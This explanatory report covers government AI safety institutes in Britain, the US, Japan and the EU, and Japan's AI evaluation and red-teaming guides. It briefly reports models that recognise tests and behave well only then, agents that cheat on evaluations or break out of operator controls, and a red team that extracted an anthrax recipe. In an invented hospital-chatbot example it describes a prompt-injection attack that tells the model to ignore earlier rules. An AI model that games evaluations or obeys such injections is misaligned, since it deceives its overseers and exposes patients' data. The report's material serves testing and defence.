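# The Japan AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office

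## Why governments set up bodies to test AI models

In February 2024, Japan and the European Union each set up a public body to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence: the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and the European AI Office. J-AISI is small, and its secretariat is inside the IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology. It does research and gives advice but has no powers over companies. The AI Office is part of the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It studies AI models and enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that binds the companies behind general-purpose models, such as those in ChatGPT.

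Both bodies followed British and American examples from late 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Ten countries besides the UK now have similar organisations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and Britain helped set up several of them.

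### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The model is the trained software underneath a product. Its developers do not program its abilities one by one, and they often learn what it can do only by trying it. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, keep it from helping with harmful work.

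One of UK AISI's capability tests requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished much faster, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Because the attack is divided into steps, testers can record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. A model that refuses to hack may still know how, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, as the agency explained in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026).

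A safeguard test checks whether the protections on a model work. In the simplest kind, the tester asks for something the model should refuse. In a session that a New York Times reporter watched, four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it declined.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The same four experts then ran a custom algorithm that sent the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That time is a rough measure of how long the safeguard delays an attacker. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a team that gives up after a day might have succeeded in a week.

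A model could also pass a test of its behaviour by recognising the test and behaving well only while it lasts. UK AISI studies whether models do this, and CAISI has published research on a related problem, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on their evaluations. A good result is evidence of how a model behaves under test conditions, but it may not carry over to ordinary use.

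### Why governments wanted testers of their own

Developers run all of these tests themselves. They also decide which results to publish and when a product is safe enough to sell. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who created UK AISI, told the New York Times. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* described AI safety claims as still resting entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because two governments had by then tested dozens of models, though with the companies' consent.

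Private auditors could in principle provide this independence. But Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances has some force, because testers need knowledge that states keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work.

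Governments also lacked people who understood the technology. Sunak recalled that at a Downing Street meeting in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him the pace of development surprised even them. A ministry without engineers cannot check such a statement. An institute that hires researchers and gives them models to test can at least tell ministers what current systems do.

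### From Hiroshima and Bletchley to the first institutes

Two diplomatic efforts in 2023 led governments to set up institutions in response to these worries. In May the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency and opened the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on common principles for advanced AI. On 30 October the G7 published the resulting guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under the code, companies should identify and reduce risks before and after release, using methods that include red teaming and independent external testing. The code did not create a public body to do the testing.

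President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, making it federal policy that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Two days later Sunak opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the British institute. The American institute dates from the same meeting, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki entry. Japan, the EU and other governments at the summit agreed with leading developers that states should have a part in testing models before and after release. The summit led to the first public bodies to carry out the evaluations that the Hiroshima text had asked for. A year later several such bodies formed an international network.

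### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". Its staff track AI development and evaluate risks to national security and public safety. They also research remedies, including better safeguards and ways to keep control of a model that does not do what its developers intend. They advise policymakers, work with developers and share findings with allied governments.

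When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, directed it towards security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. Its researchers have interpreted this broadly enough to keep studying how AI manipulates human behaviour, and in 2025 they published findings that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

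The reported figures for the institute's budget look inconsistent because some are totals and others are annual spending. The British government granted the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint in September 2026; at that rate the grant would last more than three years. In May 2026, The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million. That total cannot include the additional £120 million the government announced on 24 October 2026, which AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

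The official figure is "over 100 technical staff", and the institute's website gives no total headcount. The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably leaves out many policy and support staff. Pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but many recruits turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to join.

UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Its researchers also do not learn how companies trained the leading models they test. The institute has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the red team. The institute also has a research agreement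 with Google DeepMind and an agreement with Microsoft. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI wrote and released for anyone to use.

However, UK AISI shares many results only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot fully judge how serious the gaps were or how well the developers closed them.

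### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. Under Biden, his technology adviser Elizabeth Kelly led CAISI, which worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. It signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024.

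The Trump administration gave the US AI Safety Institute a new name and purpose in June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," the Commerce Department said in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The old institute's standards had been voluntary, so the change lifted no legal limit, but it did change the subject of the tests. According to the current task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It should also assess foreign adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and help industry write voluntary standards.

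CAISI is also to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This bears directly on Europe, because the AI Office regulates American technologies. CAISI might share testing methods with the AI Office, but it also has instructions to resist some of what the office does.

The long title of the NIST page reflects the centre's third name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* gives the wording of the order. Within two weeks the centre was using the abbreviation CAISSI. Its agreements and most of its published work carry the older name, CAISI, so the centre is easier to follow under that name.

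In May 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model were alarming officials in Washington, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreements cover testing before release, assessment after release and joint research, and CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI doesn't need an agreement for all of its testing. NIST lists an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. A tester needs no permission to evaluate such models, but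 gets no access to them before the public does.

CAISI does all this on about $10 million a year. In November, the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put that at about one-eighth of the British budget, which is consistent with the £66 million above at 2026 exchange rates. According to the report, the administration had hired and dismissed a director within days in April, the successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

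It continued to issue guidance. In October, it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its operator's controls without being instructed to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Congress could make the centre harder for any one administration to rearrange by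 writing it into law. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI has no legal powers over developers. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. NIST's list of tasks uses the term "voluntary agreements". An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a fuller but still voluntary procedure. The NSA decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that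 nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the procedure, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted.

The administration kept this position through the autumn. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits. The accord is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but what they will do about AI is "as yet unclear" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

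### Testing by agreement and testing by right

UK AISI and CAISI thus have nearly the same legal position, though they differ greatly in funding and stability. Each can test a closed model only if the developer agrees. The developer can refuse, offer the model late or withhold information without legal penalty. Third parties can also interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and British access stopped for 17 days.

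A regulator's work starts with a legal duty on the company. One example is the American AI Security Act, a bill that Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the right to test would be of little use without enough staff to meet the deadline. The bill would give that right to the NSA, not to CAISI.

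Voluntary testing agreements can bring cooperation that a legal right to test does not guarantee. Companies have given testers models with the safeguards removed and worked with them on fixes, while a company that expects a fine may well do only what the law requires. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. It is hard to tell from outside how much this affects UK AISI or CAISI, because so many of their results are private.

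Like the British and American institutes, J-AISI can test a closed model only if the developer lets it. The AI Office can demand documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU and can evaluate the model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

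## How Japan founded its AI Safety Institute and what it may do

In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would set up an AI safety institute. J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024, only about a month and a half later, according to its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto. In a sponsored interview with Mynavi News in 2026, he said ministries could move that fast because they were already drafting the AI Guidelines for Business, non-binding guidance for companies that appeared in April 2024. In January 2024, officials had also begun comparing those guidelines with NIST's framework for managing AI risks to check that the two were compatible, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The comparison became the institute's first publication.

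METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the notice Japan's economy ministry issued the day the institute opened, lists three provisional tasks: research on standards for AI safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and cooperation with foreign institutes such as the British and American ones. J-AISI was to work out how AI should be tested, but the notice does not mention it testing companies' models itself. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, was still in charge in July 2026. She spent two decades at IBM Japan before joining the insurer Sompo, where she remains a senior executive responsible for data.

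### Three roles

In a July 2026 overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) says its purpose is to support public and private efforts to use AI safely, which it does through three roles. It supports the government by studying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drafting standards. It acts as Japan's hub for AI safety, collecting the latest work from industry and universities and bringing companies, ministries and research institutes together. Abroad, it works with other institutes and international organisations towards a common view of how to evaluate AI.

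The institute uses these roles to summarize its own work, and the wording has varied. *Japan AI Safety Institute's AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果 (2026)*, a Japanese overview from January, lists cooperation with research institutes as the third role and puts foreign relations under the hub. The tasks are much the same in both versions.

J-AISI covers more than the security risks that the British institute now focuses on. In its 2025 report, J-AISI defined AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as protection against attack. It also counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. About 30 people therefore have to cover subjects from hacking to the quality of the data in a hospital's AI system.

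### Who decides what

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI, along with five related organisations. The five are IPA, which houses the secretariat, and four public research institutes: AIST for industrial technology, NICT for communications, NII for informatics, and RIKEN for the natural sciences. At the launch METI named nine ministries and agencies, most of them concerned with technology, security or foreign policy. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later. Hiramoto explained that as AI spread, J-AISI had sought out ministries whose fields use it.

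The Council of AISI is the highest level. Its members are bureau-chief-level officials from the ministries, together with the related organisations, and the Cabinet Office leads it and provides its staff. The council develops the government's policy on AI safety, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to it. Below the council is the AISI Steering Committee, chaired by Murakami, where division-chief-level officials and the five organisations decide important matters in running the institute, including its projects. The secretariat in IPA carries out the work, with teams for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. It can draw on the research institutes under an August 2024 partnership agreement, and on a working group, mostly of private companies, that studies AI in fields such as health care and robotics.

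Murakami can therefore shape J-AISI's programme, but she needs the ministries' support even for that, and she does not set Japan's policy on AI safety. She does not control the money either. *METI's AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進 (2026)*, a plan for strengthening the institute, describes a recent grant that the Cabinet Office transfers to METI, which passes it to IPA. IPA then hires companies for part of the work.

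The Cabinet Office leads on policy, while METI and the Digital Agency supervise IPA. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work and having both it and METI provide steady funding. *Japan's Cabinet Office's AISI機能強化の方向性（案） (2026)*, a 7 April paper on how to strengthen J-AISI, notes that this would require a change in the law. The institute's July overview still lists only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

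J-AISI complained about this arrangement within a year of its founding. In its 2025 report, it described Japan's governance structure as "multi-layered and difficult to be flexible and agile". It called itself a "virtual organization", whose members work under different rules and systems for handling information. This is a practical problem because the institute may have to keep a developer's secrets.

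IPA's English name also seems to have changed, though the initials are the same. METI's launch notice and J-AISI's 2025 report both use "Information-technology Promotion Agency". J-AISI's overview of 1 July 2026 uses "Innovation Platform Agency" on two slides and the older "IT Promotion Agency" on another, so the change was probably recent. The Cabinet Office was still using the agency's old Japanese name in April.

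### The AI Promotion Act

When J-AISI opened, Japan had no general law on AI. Parliament passed one in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The government translates its official title as the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Deployment of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology, but it is usually called the AI Promotion Act.

The Act is mainly about getting Japan to develop and use more AI. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, classed the bill as a "basic law", a type of Japanese statute that sets the direction of policy and gives general responsibilities to the state, companies and citizens. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every minister and is headed by the prime minister. It also requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and commits it to building shared research facilities, training people,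 writing guidelines and helping to form international norms.

The bill contained no new regulations or penalties. It does not require developers to have a licence, or to test a model or show it to the government before release. Existing rules still apply in fields such as finance, medicine and self-driving cars, and ministries have been revising them to account for AI.

In February 2024, the month J-AISI opened, a Liberal Democratic Party team outlined a stricter bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa suspects that the team worried less about harm in Japan than about foreign criticism of Japan for having no adequate law. That August, the government set up an expert panel on AI legislation. J-AISI's director, Murakami, was its deputy chair and so helped prepare the law, which left the institute without powers.

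Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. It lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and then give companies guidance and advice. The Cabinet Office leads this work, with other ministries taking part. A company that rejects the advice faces no penalty under the Act, although publicity or a sector regulator might still make it reconsider.

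J-AISI has only a supporting role in Article 16 investigations. In the April paper, Japan's Cabinet Office listed "technical support" for them among the institute's future activities, and gave deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and discrimination by AI in education and hiring as examples. J-AISI's experts might, for instance, explain to officials how a hiring system came to reject certain applicants, but the officials would open the inquiry and deal with the company. The arrangement does not let J-AISI demand documents or models on its own authority.

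### The Basic Plan and the target of 200 staff

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the Act on 23 December 2025. The plan's stated aim was to make Japan the best place in the world to develop and use AI, and it warned that Japan was falling behind even countries with smaller economies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). According to METI, the plan includes thoroughly strengthening J-AISI, with a capacity to evaluate models. In a draft, the government had proposed to double the institute's staff "immediately" from about 30, The Legal Wire reported.

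Press reports have also mentioned a target of 200 people, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set at a meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December 2025. She told the ministers for AI and for the economy to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry, "aiming for" a body of 200 on the scale of Britain's, but gave no date for reaching that size. The Cabinet Office reproduced her instructions in its April paper.

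Officials have planned for fewer. Under their roadmap in the April paper, J-AISI would grow to 60 people in the fiscal year that began that month and to 100 by fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029. That would be half the prime minister's figure, and British staff numbers may well have changed again by then.

### The revision of July 2026

Takaichi had asked in December for a fuller plan by the following summer, mainly to add investment targets and regulatory reforms. By the time the government released a draft on 19 June 2026, AI-assisted hacking had become a leading concern. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) linked the change to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company says can find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws. The Cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July, after public comment.

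The Japanese text contains more about J-AISI than the news reports did. *Japan's Cabinet Office's 人工知能基本計画（案） (2026)*, the version that went to the AI Strategic Headquarters just before the Cabinet decision, describes J-AISI as the body responsible for technical evaluation of AI models and says it needs further strengthening. The government wants the institute to write safety and security guidelines for AI agents, share information about flaws and incidents with other countries, and help set international standards. It also wants J-AISI to evaluate high-performance AI "actively" to deter events that threaten national security, a kind of work that was not among the institute's 2024 tasks.

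Two of the plan's detailed measures give J-AISI specific tasks. One is part of Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity programme led by the Cabinet Secretariat. J-AISI is to collect information on the cyber capabilities of AI models and evaluate them, while the government works more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. According to Asia Today's report on the June draft, these links are meant to give the government access to the newest Japanese and foreign models. The government would then use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster.

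The Cabinet Office leads the other measure, a "fundamental" strengthening of J-AISI. The government is to recruit technical specialists, build evaluation facilities, and develop the ability to control models technically and share information in a crisis. It must also set up a way for evaluation results to change regulations, guidelines and ministry practice. This could matter as much as the new staff, because officials can currently ignore J-AISI's findings, and the plan would at least create a procedure for acting on them.

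The plan's passages on J-AISI contain no staff number, date or budget, and they give it no new legal powers. But the government promises to use Article 16 more nimbly and to keep the AI Promotion Act under constant review because of the risks from high-performance AI. A later amendment could go further, but the plan does not propose one.

In October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, under which the two share information about model evaluation and develop tests together. The main points in the Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum do not include access to models before release. Japan's later efforts to get access to Mythos went well beyond this memorandum.

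### Staff and money in 2026

J-AISI hardly grew in its second year. It had about 30 people in January 2025, counting part-timers. In the February 2026 interview, Hiramoto said it had about 20 full-time staff and about 10 who also held other jobs. The Cabinet Office counted 31 in April, including people on loan from IPA and RIKEN.

To reach 60 staff, J-AISI has been hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers, and in February 2026 the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend it officials. The plan then was for 13 to arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years. Five were to work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and finance, and three on security. Most of the others would handle administration. Ministries can supply officials quickly, but those on short loans may leave soon after learning the job. Ichikawa blames similar short-term transfers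 for some of the trouble in Japan's earlier AI strategies, because the Cabinet Office depended on transferred staff for its expertise.

J-AISI's budget has risen much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office puts J-AISI's funding in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget at ¥380 million, or about $2.5 million at the exchange rate in its paper. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much. That is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what UK AISI spends in a year.

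The comparison somewhat overstates J-AISI's funding, because a supplementary budget is a one-off and part of the money goes to AIST for research on the safety of robots that work beside people. The rest is for methods of checking AI output in Japanese, tools and guidelines for AI agents, and preparatory studies for a facility to test advanced models before release. METI's January plan covers part of the programme and sets targets of one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. With about 30 staff, J-AISI will have to buy much of this from companies and research institutes, and it could end up with good tools but few staff who know how they work.

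### The argument over a small advisory body

Ichikawa gives the fullest defence of Japan's preference for voluntary guidance. He argues that strict rules made in advance are hard to pass in the Japanese legal system and hard to change once a technology has moved on, while officials can revise a guideline much faster. Most Japanese companies follow government guidance even when it does not bind them, so a law might add little except delay. Hiramoto similarly said that new AI technology arrives every few months, while laws and regulations take years.

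He also offers a cultural explanation, that the Japanese public fears advanced AI less than Western publics do because of religion and a popular culture full of friendly robots. This is less convincing because it rests on broad contrasts between "East" and "West", and the Japanese government's alarm over Mythos in 2026 looked much like the alarm in Washington. His argument about compliance is stronger, though he acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that criminals will ignore them. It is also unclear whether the habit of compliance extends to American developers, whose models worry the Japanese government most.

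An advisory body also suits Japan's international position. In Ichikawa's view, Japan can help different national systems work together, and it is well placed to do so as the only Asian member of the G7. It cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or through regulation as the EU does. An institute that does not regulate can talk to both American and EU officials without having to defend a law of its own.

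Defenders can also point to what the small staff has produced. Speaking for his own institute in a paid article, Hiramoto listed its guides, teaching materials and testing tools, and said that foreign colleagues see J-AISI as a team that works very hard for its size. A small staff can still produce a lot of work. The American centre had about 30 people in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's comparison, and went on to complete more than 40 evaluations.

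The harshest criticism comes from the government's own Cabinet Office. In an assessment at the end of its April paper, it concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. Japan's research institutes know a good deal about AI safety, but J-AISI had not managed to direct them and only used their results. The NII created a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors largely built a tool that checks models for harmful output. J-AISI was also not examining models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

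This assessment comes from a paper arguing for a bigger institute, so its authors had reason to emphasise the failings. But in January METI, which supervises IPA and had less reason to find fault, also described J-AISI's staff and budget as weak. It added that Japan was poorly prepared for incidents with advanced AI systems whose causes are hard to trace. J-AISI itself had reported a year earlier that limits on civil-service pay made it hard to recruit. The Liberal Democratic Party committee wanted to let J-AISI pay specialists more than civil servants earn.

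The Cabinet Office now proposes a "Japanese model" that borrows from several countries. J-AISI would have its own evaluators, like the British and American institutes, and would build tests with companies and researchers, as Singapore, Canada and South Korea do. If the government decided it needed new rules, binding or not, J-AISI would give technical help with them. Under the roadmap, it would first build a test facility and then run evaluations, including tests of whether a model can help make chemical or biological weapons.

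The same paper gives J-AISI the purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government also presents the institute as a neutral third party that checks whether AI is safe. These aims are compatible as long as safe products win customers' trust, but they conflict when an evaluation finds a serious fault in a model that ministries are eager to use. J-AISI would then be reporting to a council of those same ministries.

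More staff and money could fix most of the weaknesses on the Cabinet Office's list, but they would not oblige developers to cooperate. To address this, the ruling party's committee proposed that J-AISI sign cooperation agreements with the world's main developers, which would then commission it to evaluate their models before release. For that to happen, J-AISI would have to become good enough at testing that companies want its opinion, and most of the leading ones can already go to the institutes in London or Washington.

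## Japan's guides and tools for testing AI systems

Most of J-AISI's publications explain how companies can test AI systems themselves. The two main ones are the Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety and the Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety, both first published in September 2024. Both are non-binding and build on the government's AI Guidelines for Business.

### What the evaluation guide covers

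J-AISI revised the evaluation guide in March 2025 to cover systems that handle images as well as text. The current edition, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), dates from 7 July 2026 and adds coverage of AI agents. It is for companies that develop AI or build it into services, especially the managers who run such projects and the executives responsible for them.

The guide covers systems built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. J-AISI took six of the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business as the key elements of AI safety: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It then searched American, British and Singaporean documents for things to test that relate to at least one of them. The guide now has ten perspectives for LLM systems and a two-part eleventh perspective for agents.

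| Perspective | Example of what a tester checks |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Does the system withhold information that could help with crime, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction? |
| False information and manipulation | Do answers match the source documents, and can users tell that a machine wrote them? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer change when only the person's sex, age or nationality changes? |
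| High-risk and unintended use | Does the system refuse, or answer harmlessly, when someone uses it for another purpose? |
| Privacy | Can a user extract personal data, or piece it together from several answers? |
| Security | Can an attacker make the system reveal secrets or carry out unintended operations? |
| Explainability | Does the system show its sources or its reasoning? |
| Robustness | Do answers stay consistent when a question is repeated, reworded or misspelt? |
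| Data quality | Is the data accurate and undamaged, and does the company know where it came from? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and documents allow someone to trace the cause of a problem? |
| Observation and control: autonomous behaviour | Can staff notice an agent drifting from its task, and stop it? |
| Observation and control: outside environment | Can staff see which tools and other agents it uses, and step in? |

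J-AISI says the list is not exhaustive. The list focuses on direct effects on users and connected systems because experts in Japan and abroad are still discussing how to evaluate effects on society at large.

Agents need a separate evaluation perspective because they choose their own steps and react to what they find. Tests before launch therefore cannot show everything they might do. J-AISI advises companies to limit what an agent can access, monitor it while it works and make sure a person can stop it. It also suggests recording the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Some people argue on safety grounds that companies should not keep this text, so J-AISI suggests encrypting it and decrypting it only after something has gone wrong.

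### Who should test, when and how

Companies are to do most of the testing themselves. Developers test the training data and the model, and companies that build the model into a service test the finished system. The people who built a system normally evaluate it first, but the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) also sees value in using experts who did not work on it, from inside or outside the company. Some Japanese firms already sell outside evaluations, which are not yet common. J-AISI expects the practice to grow and points to accounting, where outside audits are well established.

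Testing should continue after launch, because changes in a database or a connected service can change the answers users get.

The guide divides the methods into technical and management evaluation. Technical evaluation includes automated tools, red teaming, benchmarks, and inspection of settings and logs. For agents, testers first check the design and permissions on paper. They then run the agent in realistic conditions, attack it, and check whether the alarms and the means of stopping it work. Management evaluation covers the company, using staff exercises and document reviews. Evaluators might check whether everyone knows who is responsible when an agent causes damage, and whether executives have decided how much risk to accept.

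### An invented example: a hospital chatbot

The following example and its results are invented. A hospital in Osaka has a chatbot on its website that answers patients' questions about appointments, tests and medicines. The chatbot runs on an outside developer's LLM and uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches the hospital's documents and gives the model what it finds, along with the patient's question.

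To test for false information, a nurse asks how long to fast before a certain blood test. The right answer is ten hours, but the chatbot says six. For RAG systems, the guide suggests scoring four comparisons, which together can locate the error:

- **Question and answer.** The chatbot answered the question, so this score is good.
- **Question and retrieved document.** The search found a leaflet about fasting, so this score is good too.
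- **Answer and retrieved document.** The leaflet says six hours, so the chatbot reported it faithfully.
- **Correct answer and retrieved document.** These disagree, because the leaflet is an old one that nobody deleted.

The hospital should delete the leaflet. Replacing the model would not help, although a tester who saw only the wrong answer might well have blamed the model.

This test works only if someone has written down the correct answer. J-AISI warns that companies must check the facts in both their reference answers and the documents the system searches. In a hospital, this checking takes up doctors' and nurses' time.

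To test robustness, the nurse repeats the same question, rewords it and adds typing errors, then checks whether the answer changes. She tests for unintended use by asking the chatbot to diagnose chest pain, which it was not meant to do.

J-AISI does not set pass marks. Each organisation must decide what level it needs on each perspective, based on its system and the information it handles. A hotel and a hospital could run the same test and accept very different error rates. Any industry can use the guide as a result, but a company's claim to have followed it is little evidence of how safe its system is.

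### Red teaming in 15 steps

J-AISI based the first edition of its red-teaming guide on official guidelines, published literature and industry practice. It then ran its own attacks on a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system and used what it learned in the second edition, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). That edition describes a red-teaming process of 15 steps in three stages and comes with Japanese-language samples of the documents a red team should produce.

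Steps 1 to 5 cover planning and preparation. The organisation sets up a red team, finds the money and people, plans the work, prepares the system and agrees whom to call if something goes wrong. At the fictional hospital, the chatbot's managers propose the exercise and an executive approves it. The team needs someone who can plan and carry out attacks and someone who knows the AI system. Nobody on the hospital's staff can carry out attacks, so it hires someone who can and takes precautions to protect confidential information. The team finds out which filters check questions and answers. It also warns the staff who monitor the network, because they may have to ignore or switch off some alarms.

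In steps 6 to 10, the team plans and carries out attacks. It first develops risk scenarios, which describe the harm an attack could do. To do this, it considers how the system is built, how people use it, what information needs protection and which evaluation perspectives matter. Specialists in the field help, and the team concentrates on attacks likely to work and do serious damage. The hospital's team chooses the risk that a stranger could find out who has an appointment at the cancer clinic.

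The team then writes attack scenarios, which set out how someone could cause that harm. In one, the attacker claims to be a nurse and asks for Tuesday's patients. In another, the attacker types an instruction to ignore all earlier rules and print the appointment list, a technique called prompt injection. The team carries out the attacks, records them and then follows up on the results. If two of 50 attempts produced real names, for example, the team would report such a serious flaw immediately rather than wait for the final report.

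**Reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15).** The team analyses the results, has the people concerned review its report and presents the final version. The organisation then plans improvements, makes them and follows them up. The hospital discovers that the chatbot's search function could open the appointments folder. A filter that blocks anyone claiming to be a nurse would stop one of the two attacks, but removing the function's access to the folder stops both. The team then repeats the attacks to check the fix.

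The second stage needs so much expertise that J-AISI wrote its most detailed instructions for it. These should help a large company with its own security department, but a small hospital would probably still have to pay someone else to do this stage.

### What the tools automate

J-AISI also offers two free, open-source tools. In the Mynavi News interview, Hiramoto said that written guidelines alone can leave companies unsure what to do in practice. One tool evaluates the safety of AI systems. The other is a red-teaming tool that checks whether an AI system a company plans to adopt breaks the company's own requirements.

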